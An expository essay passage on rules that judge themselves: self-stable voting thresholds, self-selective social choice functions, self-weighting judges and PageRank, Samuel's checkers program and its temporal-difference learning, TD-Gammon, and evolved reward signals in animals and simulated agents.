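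Now suppose that the 60 members prefer a threshold of 51 votes and the 40 prefer 67. If the club starts at 51, it keeps that threshold, because 40 votes aren't enough to change it. If it starts at 67, it keeps that one too, because 60 votes are seven short. The result depends on the starting threshold, just as it depended on the starting examiner when two examiners each preferred themselves.

### Rules that survive their own vote

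In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) call a voting rule self-stable if a group using it would not vote to replace it. A rule that requires *s* votes for a change is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than *s* members prefer that threshold to *s*. A self-stable rule needn't be any member's favourite.

Which rules pass depends on why members prefer one threshold to another. In the model, the group will later vote on a change to the status quo. Each member knows only the probability that she'll favour the change, and these probabilities are independent. She wants whichever side she ends up on to win. Members more likely to favour the change never have a higher favourite threshold than those less likely to, and everyone likes a threshold less the further it lies from their favourite on either side.

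If every member of a club has the same probability of favouring change, they all want a simple majority, even if they are so conservative that the probability is only 0.01. Suppose a member of a club of 100 learns that 30 members will favour a change, but not which 30. She has a 70 per cent chance of being among the other 70, so she'd like the larger side to win. The same reasoning applies to any split, so the threshold she prefers depends on how her probability of favouring change compares with everyone else's. In a club where these probabilities are equal and the number of members is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule.

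Voters who differ in how likely they are to favour change can prefer different voting thresholds. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, whose probabilities of favouring change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of 2 votes, the fourth prefers 3, and the fifth prefers 4.

| Threshold in force | Who votes to change it | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|
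| 1 | everyone, to raise it | 5 |
| 2 | the fourth and fifth, to raise it to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | the first three, to lower it to 2 | 3 |
| 4 | the first four, to lower it to 3 | 4 |
| 5 | everyone, to lower it | 5 |

Every row has enough votes, so no rule is stable, and the group can switch between 2 and 3 forever. Under the model's formula, moving from 3 to 2 raises the first three voters' chance of getting their way by only about 0.2 of a percentage point. A small penalty for holding a vote would presumably stop the cycle, but the model doesn't include one.

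A group always has at least one self-stable rule if it contains only two types of voter or rules out thresholds below a majority. The more general remedy is a constitution with two thresholds, one for ordinary business and another for changing the first. Simple majority for ordinary business with unanimity for amendments is self-stable in every society, because some member always wants the ordinary threshold to be no lower than a majority and some member always wants it no higher, so no proposal to change it can win unanimous support. A constitution that sets the ordinary threshold at the median of the members' preferred thresholds and requires at least a majority to amend it is also always self-stable.

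A group that requires a simple majority for laws and two-thirds for amendments, as is common, may vote to change its rule for passing laws. Suppose that 5 of 16 voters each have a 0.01 chance of favouring change and the other 11 each have a 0.99 chance. All 11 want a threshold below a majority, and they can amend the rule because 11 of 16 is just over two-thirds.

California's voting rule for school bonds and taxes was harder to meet than to change. These measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a proposition to change that requirement needed only a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent, which wouldn't have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

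Adding a second threshold, for amendments, raises the question of who may change it. In the model nobody does, because the same threshold in effect applies at every higher level. Fixing that one number stops the regress. Barberà and Jackson claim only to predict which constitutions last, and one that requires unanimity for amendments could last long after most members had come to hate it.

### Rules that choose themselves

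Self-stability favours the rule already in force. In *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) set a harder test, in which a rule competes with its rivals on equal terms and must win when it is itself used to choose among them.

The voting rules here are social choice functions, which take every voter's ranking of the options and return one option. Voters care only about results, so they rank the functions by what each would choose, and we can then apply any of the functions to those rankings. A function is self-selective on that occasion if it returns itself. Voters are indifferent between functions that would choose the same option, so a function has to return itself under at least one way of breaking such ties.

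Passing once is easy. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with 19 voters and four options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

The plurality rule counts first places and picks d. Plurality with a runoff puts d against c, the two options with the most first places, and c wins 13 to 6. The Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, so a wins with 36 points to b's 33. A Condorcet rule picks any option that beats each of the others head to head, and b does. Each rule picks a different option, so the voters rank the four rules as they rank the options, and each rule picks itself when used to choose among the rules. This leaves them no closer to a decision, for the same reason that an inductive method's support for itself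 is no grounds for trusting it.

Koray calls a voting rule universally self-selective if it picks itself whatever the voters' rankings are, however many options they have, and whichever finite list of rival rules it faces. He adds two mild conditions, neutrality and unanimity. A neutral rule ignores the options' names, so swapping two names in every ranking swaps them in the result. A unanimous rule picks any option that every voter ranks first. Koray proved that when there are at least three options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always picks the first choice of one particular voter.

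The Borda count is an ordinary voting rule that can fail to choose itself. Suppose two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, b wins with 9 points to a's 8. Now suppose the voters use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and the rule "do whatever the first voter wants", which picks a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship. With only two candidates, the Borda count picks the one most voters prefer, so it picks the dictatorship.

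The theorem follows from a result that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

1. Suppose F picks x from a set that also contains y. Put F against a single rival that would pick y. Voters rank F against the rival just as they rank x against y, and F must pick itself. By neutrality, F must therefore also pick x when x and y are the only options.
2. So whatever F picks from a larger set must beat every other member of the set in a contest of two under F. If F's verdicts on three options ran in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, no option would beat both of the others, and F could not pick any of them.
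3. F's verdicts on pairs therefore put the options in an order. Whether x comes above y depends only on how voters rank those two, and x comes above y if everyone prefers it.
4. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only an order that copies one voter's ranking meets these conditions for every possible set of rankings.

Majority voting fails at the second step. If three voters rank the options abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The converse of the theorem holds because a dictator most prefers any function that gives her what she wants, and her own dictatorship always does.

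Unanimity also excludes the function that always picks the option one particular voter likes least. No function could give that voter a worse result, so she ranks it last, and it therefore picks itself. It passes the test of choosing itself much as the counter-inductor did, who took his failures as a reason to continue.

Koray and Slinko think that the original test is too strong to be useful, because a rule has to choose itself even when the list includes rivals that no society would consider. They relax it by admitting only efficient rivals, which never pick an option when every voter prefers some other one. A rule that isn't a dictatorship can then pass. It first discards any option that everyone ranks below some other, and then picks whichever remaining option a designated voter likes least. They point out that the result is always efficient, depends on all the voters' opinions and gives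 nobody an unfair advantage, but this description is generous. Suppose that a club is choosing between x and y, and that 99 members, including the designated voter, prefer x while one prefers y. Neither option is discarded, so the rule picks y because the designated voter likes it least.

When the rivals are efficient functions, these two kinds are the only ones that pass. Dropping the neutrality assumption doesn't avoid the problem, and letting rules return several winners leads back to the Condorcet rule. Barberà and Jackson avoid the theorem by having members vote on two options at a time and by giving the existing rule a special position. Nicolas Houy let voters judge a rule on its own merits, so they can reject dictatorship even when it would give them what they want. This seems closer to how people think about constitutions, although they surely care about the results too.

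### Judges who weight each other

A group can also let all its members judge one another and give more weight to the better judges. Suppose we define a good physicist as one whom most good physicists rate as good. The definition is circular, but *Estimating qualifications in a self-evaluating group* (Bomze and Gutjahr, 1995) explains how it can still have a definite answer. We look for a fixed point, which is a set of weights that we get back when we use it to average the members' ratings of one another.

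Take two judges, A and B, who each have one unit of credit to divide. A gives 0.6 to herself and 0.4 to B, while B gives 0.2 to A and 0.8 to himself. If their weights are *x* and *y*, with *x* + *y* = 1, then A's weight should equal the credit she receives once each judge's opinion has been weighted:

*x* = 0.6*x* + 0.2*y*.

So 0.4*x* = 0.2*y*, which makes *y* twice *x*, and the only consistent weights are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. We can also find these weights by starting with a guess and repeatedly recalculating.

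| Round | A's weight, starting at 0.5 | A's weight, starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.424 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.370 |

Each round multiplies the distance from 1/3 by 0.4, so the starting guess soon has almost no effect. Bomze and Gutjahr note that if every judge gives some credit to every judge, there is exactly one solution and this procedure finds it. The proof comes from the theory of Markov chains, which describes something that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. If a token passes from judge to judge with probabilities equal to the credit they give, a judge's weight is the share of time the token spends with them.

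But if A and B each give all their credit to themselves, the equations reduce to *x* = *x* and *y* = *y*. Every division is then consistent, so the method can't single one out.

The two school examiners were less extreme. Dividing each one's marks (9 and 4 from A, 3 and 8 from B) by their total gives consistent weights of about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, so B gets the job. But with two judges, each one's weight is proportional to the credit received from the other, so a judge can gain weight by giving the other less credit. In the example where A gave B 0.4, giving him only 0.1 would have raised her weight from 1/3 to 2/3.

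Giving better judges extra influence can make the result depend on the starting weights again. Suppose judges A and B each give 0.9 to themselves and 0.1 to the other, and each judge's influence is the square of their weight. Equal weights are consistent, but so are 0.89 for A and 0.11 for B, and the reverse. Any small lead at the start grows until the leader has 0.89. Bomze and Gutjahr suggest starting from the plain average of the ratings, which is a sensible convention, but somebody has to adopt it.

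PageRank, the method Google built its search engine on, applies the same idea to web pages. A link from one page to another counts as credit, and credit from a highly ranked page counts for more. Many pages don't link to each other, so the ratings contain many zeros. PageRank therefore models a reader who usually follows links but sometimes, typically 15 per cent of the time, jumps to a random page. The jumps ensure a single solution. Even if two judges each gave all their credit to themselves, the method would assign each half the weight, but that result would come entirely from the jumps and would not measure anything about the judges.

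Bomze and Gutjahr also tested their method against actual exam marks. In three mathematics courses at the University of Vienna, they asked students to predict their own and one another's final exam marks. Dropping incomplete questionnaires left groups of 9, 11 and 7 students. They compared the actual marks with the plain average of the predictions, with the fixed point, and with versions that gave highly rated students still more influence.

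| Group | Correlation of marks with plain average | With fixed point | With influence as the tenth power of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| II | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| III | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.61 |

The method assumes that good students are good judges of students, but in these groups they mostly weren't. The correlation between a student's mark and the accuracy of their predictions was −0.02, 0.09 and −0.23 in the three groups. Weighting helped noticeably in the second group, where better students were slightly better judges, and made the results much worse in the third. Bomze and Gutjahr suspect that weaker students judged well because instructors had corrected everyone's solutions in public. The groups are tiny, and the paper offers the results only as an illustration. Still, without the examination, the third group would have had no way to tell that its consistent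 set of weights made the results worse.

### When the series settles down

A series of choices about how to choose may end in one of the three ways the ancient sceptics described, or it may reach a point after which further steps make no difference.

*Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (Suzuki and Horita, 2017) studies groups that use the same short list of voting rules at every level and whose members care only about the final result. The series of levels converges if, at some level, every rule on the list leads to the same result. For example, suppose 60 voters rank three options abc and 40 rank them bca. The list contains plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality, which picks the option with the fewest last places.

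1. Plurality picks a. The Borda count and anti-plurality pick b.
2. The voters now choose a rule. The 60 put plurality first, because it leads to a, and the 40 put it last. Voters don't care about the order of the other two rules, so suppose that 35 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 happen to put the Borda count ahead of anti-plurality. Plurality and the Borda count both pick plurality, which leads to a. Anti-plurality picks the Borda count, which leads to b.
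3. The voters choose a rule for choosing the rule. Plurality and the Borda count now both lead to a. If the 60 rank them in that order, with anti-plurality last, and the 40 rank anti-plurality first and the Borda count last, all three rules pick plurality. Every route now leads to a, so the voters can stop.

The third step depended partly on luck. If 30 of the 60 had put the Borda count first, plurality would have picked anti-plurality with 40 votes, which leads to b. Suzuki and Horita's weaker notion of convergence requires only that some way of breaking ties works. The series can also deadlock, as it does for the 19 voters whose four rules each picked themselves. With these three rules and a very large electorate, a deadlock occurs less than 2 per cent of the time under the usual assumptions about how voters' rankings vary. Some lists of rules avoid deadlock altogether when the electorate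 is large enough to make ties negligible. One consists of the Borda count, the Hare system (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and Black's rule, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count.

A single person can face a similar series if she's unsure which theory of right action or rational choice is correct. Suppose one theory gives an operation a score of 10 and another gives it 0. She is also unsure how to combine these scores, and two methods of combining them give 7 and 3. Two methods of combining those results give 5.8 and 4.2. The gap has gone from 10 to 4 to 1.6, and if it keeps shrinking in the same proportion, the scores converge on 5 without her having to find out which theory is right. This works only if the scores measure how much better one act is than another, since a ranking alone doesn't give the size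 of the gap. The methods at each level must also narrow the gap enough for the scores to converge. If one method always takes the lowest score and another always takes the highest, the gap stays at 10 at every level.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, makes much weaker assumptions but also proves less. He starts with the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that, under standard decision theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π should calculate it, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. Economists had tried to allow for this by assuming that people take the effort of thinking into account and choose the best decision procedure. But if it's hard to choose the best action, it may be just as hard to choose the best procedure, or the best procedure for choosing procedures.

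In one of Lipman's examples, you can take $100 or bet that a 500-digit number isn't prime, which pays $200 if you're right and nothing if you're wrong. You could also try to work out whether the number is prime. You may not know how hard that would be, so you could buy a book of algorithms first, but you may be unsure about the book too. Each way of resolving an uncertainty brings new uncertainty, which adds more options. Lipman asks whether any set of options includes every way of resolving your uncertainty about the options in it.

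Lipman proves that there is. Working through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on may not reach it, even if one completes the whole infinite list. One may have to collect everything from those levels, treat the collection as a new starting point and carry on, which mathematicians call a transfinite sequence. Nobody has to think through all of this before taking the $100. The economist builds the sequence to describe your situation fully, then assumes that you take whichever option looks best to you. Lipman allows that your view may be quite wrong. If you're certain that the number is prime when it isn't, you'll take the $100 and see no reason to check.

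## Samuel's checkers program, which learned its scoring from its own scores

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that played checkers (draughts in Britain) and chose its moves by scoring positions. It improved its scoring method by comparing earlier scores with later ones produced by the same method. Samuel described the program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). In 1988, the computer scientist Richard Sutton called it the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method, which corrects a prediction by comparing it with a later one, often long before the outcome is known.

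A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent with no legal move, usually by capturing all their pieces. A computer that could follow every line of play to its end wouldn't need to score the positions in between. But Samuel put the number of choices in a complete search at about 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices per billionth of a second. So his program looked a few moves ahead and estimated which side had the better position.

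### How the program scored a position

The estimate was a weighted sum of features:

score = *w*₀*P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆.

*P* is the piece advantage, which compares the two sides' material and counts a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. The other features compare the two sides in other respects. Mobility, for example, is the number of squares one side can move to minus the number for the other. The program used 16 features at a time, from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and regularly swapped weak ones for others from the list.

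Before moving, the program worked through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, at least three moves deep and further while captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each line, then worked backwards, assuming it would choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent would choose the lowest. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of 5 or −3, and the replies to another lead to 2 or 1. The first move is worth −3 and the second is worth 1, so the program plays the second and gives the present position a score of 1. Samuel called this the backed-up score.

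### Correcting the earlier score

Samuel wanted the program to set its own weights, but he saw "a logical difficulty": the only measure of performance available was the sum he was trying to improve. He got round this by having the program look ahead. A crude method may score a position wrongly, but several moves later one side has often won a piece, which even a crude method can detect. The score backed up from those later positions should therefore be more reliable than a direct score, so the program can use it as the target for the direct score.

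At each turn the program calculated

δ = (backed-up score now) − (direct score at its previous turn).

If δ was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the features that had raised it deserved more weight and those that had lowered it deserved less. The simplest rule with this effect, which is close to what later programs use, is

new *wᵢ* = old *wᵢ* + α δ *fᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is the feature's value in the earlier position and α sets the size of the step.

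Here is one step with two features, piece advantage (weight 4) and mobility (weight 1), and α = 0.1. For now, suppose the program may change both weights.

1. At its previous turn the program was one piece ahead but had two fewer squares to move to than its opponent. The position scored 4 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 2.
2. The best line now leads to a position where it is still one piece ahead and has two more squares than its opponent. The backed-up score is 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6, so δ = 4.
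3. The weight on piece advantage rises to 4 + 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 4.4. The weight on mobility falls to 1 + 0.1 × 4 × (−2) = 0.2.
4. Under the new weights the earlier position scores 4.0 and the later one 4.8. The gap has shrunk from 4 to 0.8.

Samuel's program adjusted its weights less directly, by keeping a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of δ. The feature with the strongest correlation got the maximum weight, and the rest got much less. A feature with a third of the strongest correlation, for example, got an eighth of the maximum weight. The program also had to rescore the earlier position after each change of weights, because scores under different weights aren't comparable. Samuel neglected this at first and the weights oscillated, an early example of trouble caused by evaluator drift.

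### The constant solution

In the worked example, the gap shrank because mobility lost most of its weight. Piece advantage was the same in both positions, so a mobility weight of zero would have closed the gap completely. If both weights were zero, every position would score 0, every backed-up score would also be 0, and δ would always be 0. The same is true of any constant score. If a program scored every position 17, δ would be 0 however far ahead the program looked, but the scores wouldn't help it choose a move.

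Samuel had argued that the program would play better the closer its earlier scores came to its later ones, but he admitted in a footnote that this argument contained a fallacy. The rule measured how consistent the scores were, not whether the program won, so the program might keep only features that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board.

To fix this, Samuel calculated the piece advantage separately and didn't let the program change its weight. (Later programmers also kept learning systems from changing some of their code, for example in EURISKO, whose rules rated one another.) Suppose the weight on piece advantage is fixed at 4 and mobility currently has a weight of 0. The sides are level in pieces, the program has three more squares to move to, and the position scores 0. A turn later, the program's search finds that it can win a piece,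 so the backed-up score is 4 and the gap between the two scores, δ, is also 4. The program can't close this gap by lowering the weight on pieces, so the update raises the mobility weight to 0 + 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2, and the earlier position now scores 3.6. Mobility gained weight because it came before the capture. Over many games, the adjustable features come to predict who will win pieces.

This one term therefore set the program's goal. Samuel called it "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". He pointed out that reversing its sign would have made the program play "give-away" checkers. Learning would then only have made it better at giving its pieces away.

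Fixing the weight on piece advantage has two weaknesses. Piece advantage is only a proxy for winning, since a player can be ahead in pieces and still fail to win. The program tested separately for the actual end of the game, when a side has no legal move, and left that test out of the scoring sum. The fixed weight also doesn't strictly rule out a constant score. If some combination of the other features tracked piece advantage, the program could give that combination an opposite weight and cancel the fixed term. An exact cancellation seems unlikely with Samuel's features, but the learning rule wouldn't prevent it.

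### Alpha against Beta

For practice, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring method, and if Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. The games therefore compared whole scoring methods by their results. But the program stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and judged who was ahead, so even some of these results were estimates.

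The first series of 28 games went as follows.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha did worst against Beta just when human observers thought the program was playing best. Beta had been inheriting Alpha's improvements, so by then it was a harder opponent. Winning against Beta showed only that Alpha had improved on a recent version of itself.

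When Alpha kept losing, practice had apparently made it worse than the version it started from. Samuel compared learning to a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, where a program can get stuck because every small step leads down. After three black marks, the program therefore set the weight of its leading feature to zero and resumed learning from there. This was a programmed rule, though later accounts sometimes describe it as something Samuel did himself. Separately, he could step in by hand to restore an earlier state or make some other change if he saw that learning had gone wrong. Samuel thought the program was getting stuck on lesser peaks, but it may also have drifted towards scores that agreed with each other and had little to do with winning. A large, sudden change would help in either case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

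The program also learned the wrong lesson when opponents played badly. If an opponent blundered, the later score jumped, and the program adjusted its scoring as if it had undervalued the earlier position. For a second series, Samuel made the program learn less from unexpected rises in the score, introduced new features more slowly, and had Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games. Learning looked much steadier. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first series. Samuel warned that the figures weren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha for some of the games.

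The program became good at the middle game but stayed weak in the opening. After 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. It was already ahead in pieces in that position, so the fixed term presumably did little to help it finish.

### Masters as an outside standard

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that this kind of learning had soon reached a plateau because the list of features people had written was inadequate. He had also transcribed about 250,000 positions from the recorded games of checkers masters to use as a standard outside the program. For each feature, the program counted the alternatives to the master's move that had a lower value for that feature (*L*) and those that had a higher one (*H*), and used (*L* − *H*)/(*L* + *H*) as the weight. If 60 alternatives had lower mobility and 20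 had higher, mobility got a weight of 0.5.

The masters' moves don't change when the program's weights do, so the program gains nothing here by giving every position the same score. But the method teaches the program to imitate the masters, and Samuel acknowledged that a recorded move might be wrong or only one of several good ones. The program learned much faster this way because it could study 300 to 600 recorded moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

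The program drew five games and lost one against Robert Nealey, the US blind checkers champion. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. The encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* reports that the program once beat one of America's best players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work gave the false impression that checkers was a solved game, and researchers largely ignored it for more than 25 years.

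### What the final result adds

Later temporal-difference programs kept Samuel's comparison between successive scores and added the result of the game. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro. A neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, takes a position and estimates the probability of winning from it. If *V* is this estimate and *r* is the reward, the error after each move is

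δ = *r* + *V*(next position) − *V*(present position).

The reward is 0 on every move except one that wins the game, where we can set it to 1. The winning move ends the game, so there is no next position to score, and we use 0 for its *V*.

Now suppose the network gives every position the same value, *c*. Between moves the error is 0 + *c* − *c* = 0, just as in Samuel's program. But the error on the last move is 1 − *c* after a win and 0 − *c* after a loss. With *c* = 0.5, these are 0.5 and −0.5. No value of *c* makes both zero, so a constant value has no error only if every game ends the same way, in which case it's correct.

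The correction then spreads back to earlier positions. Suppose positions A, B and C always come in that order and lead to a win. Each starts with a value of 0.5, and each update moves a value halfway to its target.

| After game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

TD-Gammon compares only C with the actual result. It still adjusts A using B and B using C, but the chain of estimates now ends in something that isn't an estimate. The program also keeps a fading record of recent positions so that the result affects earlier estimates sooner.

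TD-Gammon's weights started at small random values, and its first games against itself often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. After about 300,000 games, the first version was roughly as good as the best earlier backgammon programs, although Tesauro had given it almost no knowledge of the game. A later version with expert features, more training and some look-ahead played at about the level of the best humans.

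Several of Samuel's problems remain even with the reward. It comes once a game and gives no information about which move decided the result, so a later blunder can lower the value the program gives a good position, and this averages out only over many games. Positions that never come up in play get no direct correction. The features can also still limit what the program learns, and adding specialised ones made TD-Gammon clearly stronger.

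Even a reward for the wrong goal rules out a constant score. If Tesauro had given the 1 for losing, a constant score would still have been wrong half the time, and the program would have learned to lose. A reward for winning is also incomplete, because some backgammon wins count double or triple, and a program that maximises only its chance of winning will ignore the difference. TD-Gammon's network had extra outputs to estimate the chances of these larger wins. The program can't learn how much they should count, because that is part of the reward, which a programmer chooses for a game and natural selection may have shaped in animals.

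## Evolution as a judge of the reward signals it builds

Animals learn partly by repeating what feels good and avoiding what hurts, so pleasure and pain work as reward signals. These signals evolved because animals with some tastes and fears left more descendants than animals with others, and passed those tastes and fears on. An animal therefore evaluates its behaviour by how it feels, while differences in survival and reproduction, which biologists call fitness, determine which tastes and fears become more common.

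### Sweetness as a stand-in for food

The psychologist Donald Campbell described this arrangement in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) and developed it in *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974). He held that new knowledge ultimately comes from trying things without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do. Such trials can be fatal. An animal that tests berries by eating a full meal of each kind will eventually poison itself, but one that dislikes bitter things can spit the berry out after a bite. Campbell called a substitute like this dislike a vicarious selector, because it takes the place of selection by death. Similarly, radar lets a ship in fog detect rocks without hitting them.

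A vicarious selector is itself a product of trial and selection. A dislike of bitterness, for example, could arise by chance and spread because many bitter plants are poisonous. Campbell pictured a hierarchy in which older selection processes supply the standards for newer ones. The regress of evaluation stops at the bottom, where animals die or have young, because these are events rather than judgements and so need no further standard. A sceptic could object that selection only keeps what led to offspring where the ancestors lived, which may be a poor guide elsewhere.

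Campbell uses saccharin to show how a selector can fail. In fruit and milk, sweetness goes with sugar, so a liking for sweet things led ancestral mammals to energy. Saccharin tastes much sweeter than sugar and supplies no energy, yet rats will work to get it. Their sense of taste is working normally, but their ancestors never encountered saccharin, so none of them left fewer descendants by liking it. Animals also learn from gut signals after they swallow, which can partly correct the preference, but those signals, like taste, are stand-ins for a food's benefit to the animal.

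A biologist watching a rat choose among natural foods might be unable to tell whether it was seeking sweetness or energy, because the same foods supply both. Saccharin separates the two because it is sweet but provides no energy. Neither goal involves descendants, though, and nothing in the rat represents its fitness. Fitness explains why rats have their tastes, but rats don't pursue it, so it wouldn't appear in a list of what they seek. Strictly speaking, natural selection has no goal either, since some variants just leave more copies than others.

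Bailey (2024) makes a related point in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* about any creature whose goals arise from within and change with its surroundings. Researchers can try to infer its rewards from its behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, but they may face the same ambiguity as the biologist watching the rat.

### Agents that inherit their goals

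An animal's senses supply information throughout its life, but as *Learning and evolution* points out, this information shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution may be able to turn it into reward signals that the animal generates for itself. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) built a simulation to see whether learning could work this way with natural selection as the only outside feedback.

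Their simulated creatures, called agents, live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Each agent has two small neural networks. An evaluation network takes what the agent senses and returns a number for how good its situation is. An action network takes the same information and chooses a move. The agent's genes set the weights of the evaluation network, which stay fixed for life, and the starting weights of the action network, which learning can change. Each turn goes as follows:

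1. The evaluation network scores the agent's present situation.
2. The agent compares this score with the one from its previous turn.
3. If the score has risen, learning makes the last move more likely in similar situations. If it has fallen, learning makes that move less likely.
4. The revised action network chooses the next move.

The program contains no formula for fitness. Agents that gather enough energy can reproduce, alone or with a neighbour, and mutations alter some of the offspring's genes. Agents that starve or get killed leave no more offspring.

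*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the simulation and specified the details. In this version, the signal for a plant is 1 when the plant is in the next square, falls to 0.5 at four squares away, and is 0 beyond that. Suppose an agent's evaluation network gives this signal a weight of 1 and ignores everything else. When the agent moves from three squares away to two, its score rises from 0.67 to 0.83, so it learns to approach. An agent with a weight of −1 learns from the same step to stay away, and probably starves. It can't correct the mistake, because learning changes only the action network.

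Learning discourages even the agent that likes being near plants from eating them, because the plant disappears when eaten and the agent's score drops to 0. To avoid this, its genes also need to give weight to its own energy level, which rises when it eats.

An agent whose evaluation weights were all zero would never learn anything. Samuel fixed one weight in his checkers program to avoid a similar problem. Here nobody fixes the weights, but agents with useless evaluations tend to leave fewer offspring.

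### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both learning and evolution with populations that had only one of them, and with two that had neither. Agents kept fixed random weights in one of these two and moved at random in the other. According to Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest on average. Those with learning alone lasted almost as long, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

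Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation partly because the original paper gave no confidence intervals or learning rates. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival in steps | Runs still going at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither, fixed weights | 905 | 133 |
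| Neither, random moves | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The combination of learning and evolution again did best, followed by learning alone. Adding evolution to learning improved the result by only about 60 steps, but 2,000 steps allow few generations, so this is a weak test of evolution. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps for the same reason.

Evolving an evaluator could be easier than evolving the behaviour directly, partly because the evaluator has fewer weights. In the rebuilt version, the evaluation network has 28 inputs and one output, so evolution has to set 28 weights. The action network has two outputs, so it has 56. An agent with roughly sensible evaluations can learn the action weights within its lifetime, whereas evolution alone has to find them by mutation, with survival and reproduction as the only feedback.

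Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. With both learning and evolution, agents then survived a mean of 1,277 steps, about 200 more than with the neural version. They credit the new way of representing policies, but they also changed the form of the evaluator, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### When inborn behaviour covered for the goals

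Learning can change what evolution produces even though animals don't pass on what they have learned, which is called the Baldwin effect. Mitchell and Forrest explain it with a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. A network has 20 connections, each of which can be on or off, and only one of the roughly one million combinations works. Genes can fix a connection or leave it open for the network to set by guessing. A network born with 19 correct connections and one wrong one gets no credit. But for a network born with 10 correct and 10 open, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so 1,000 guesses give it about a 62 per cent chance of finding the answer. Partly correct genes are therefore useful, and evolution can gradually set the remaining connections.

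Hinton and Nowlan's networks could stop guessing when they found the right combination, which assumes that they could recognise success. In Ackley and Littman's world, agents had to inherit an evaluation network to recognise it, and the network's usefulness changed over time.

Ackley and Littman tracked the genes involved in approaching food. In earlier generations, the genes for evaluating nearby food stayed nearly the same across the population, while the genes for the agents' starting behaviour varied more. This suggests natural selection was removing agents with bad evaluations, because agents had to learn to approach food and couldn't learn this without valuing it. Later in the run, the pattern reversed. Most agents were born approaching food, and the evaluation genes varied more.

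Once agents are born with the right behaviour, a mutation that makes food seem less good does less harm, so such mutations can accumulate. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because good inborn behaviour shields a bad evaluator from natural selection. An agent may then survive by approaching plants even though its evaluation network gives a low score to being near them.

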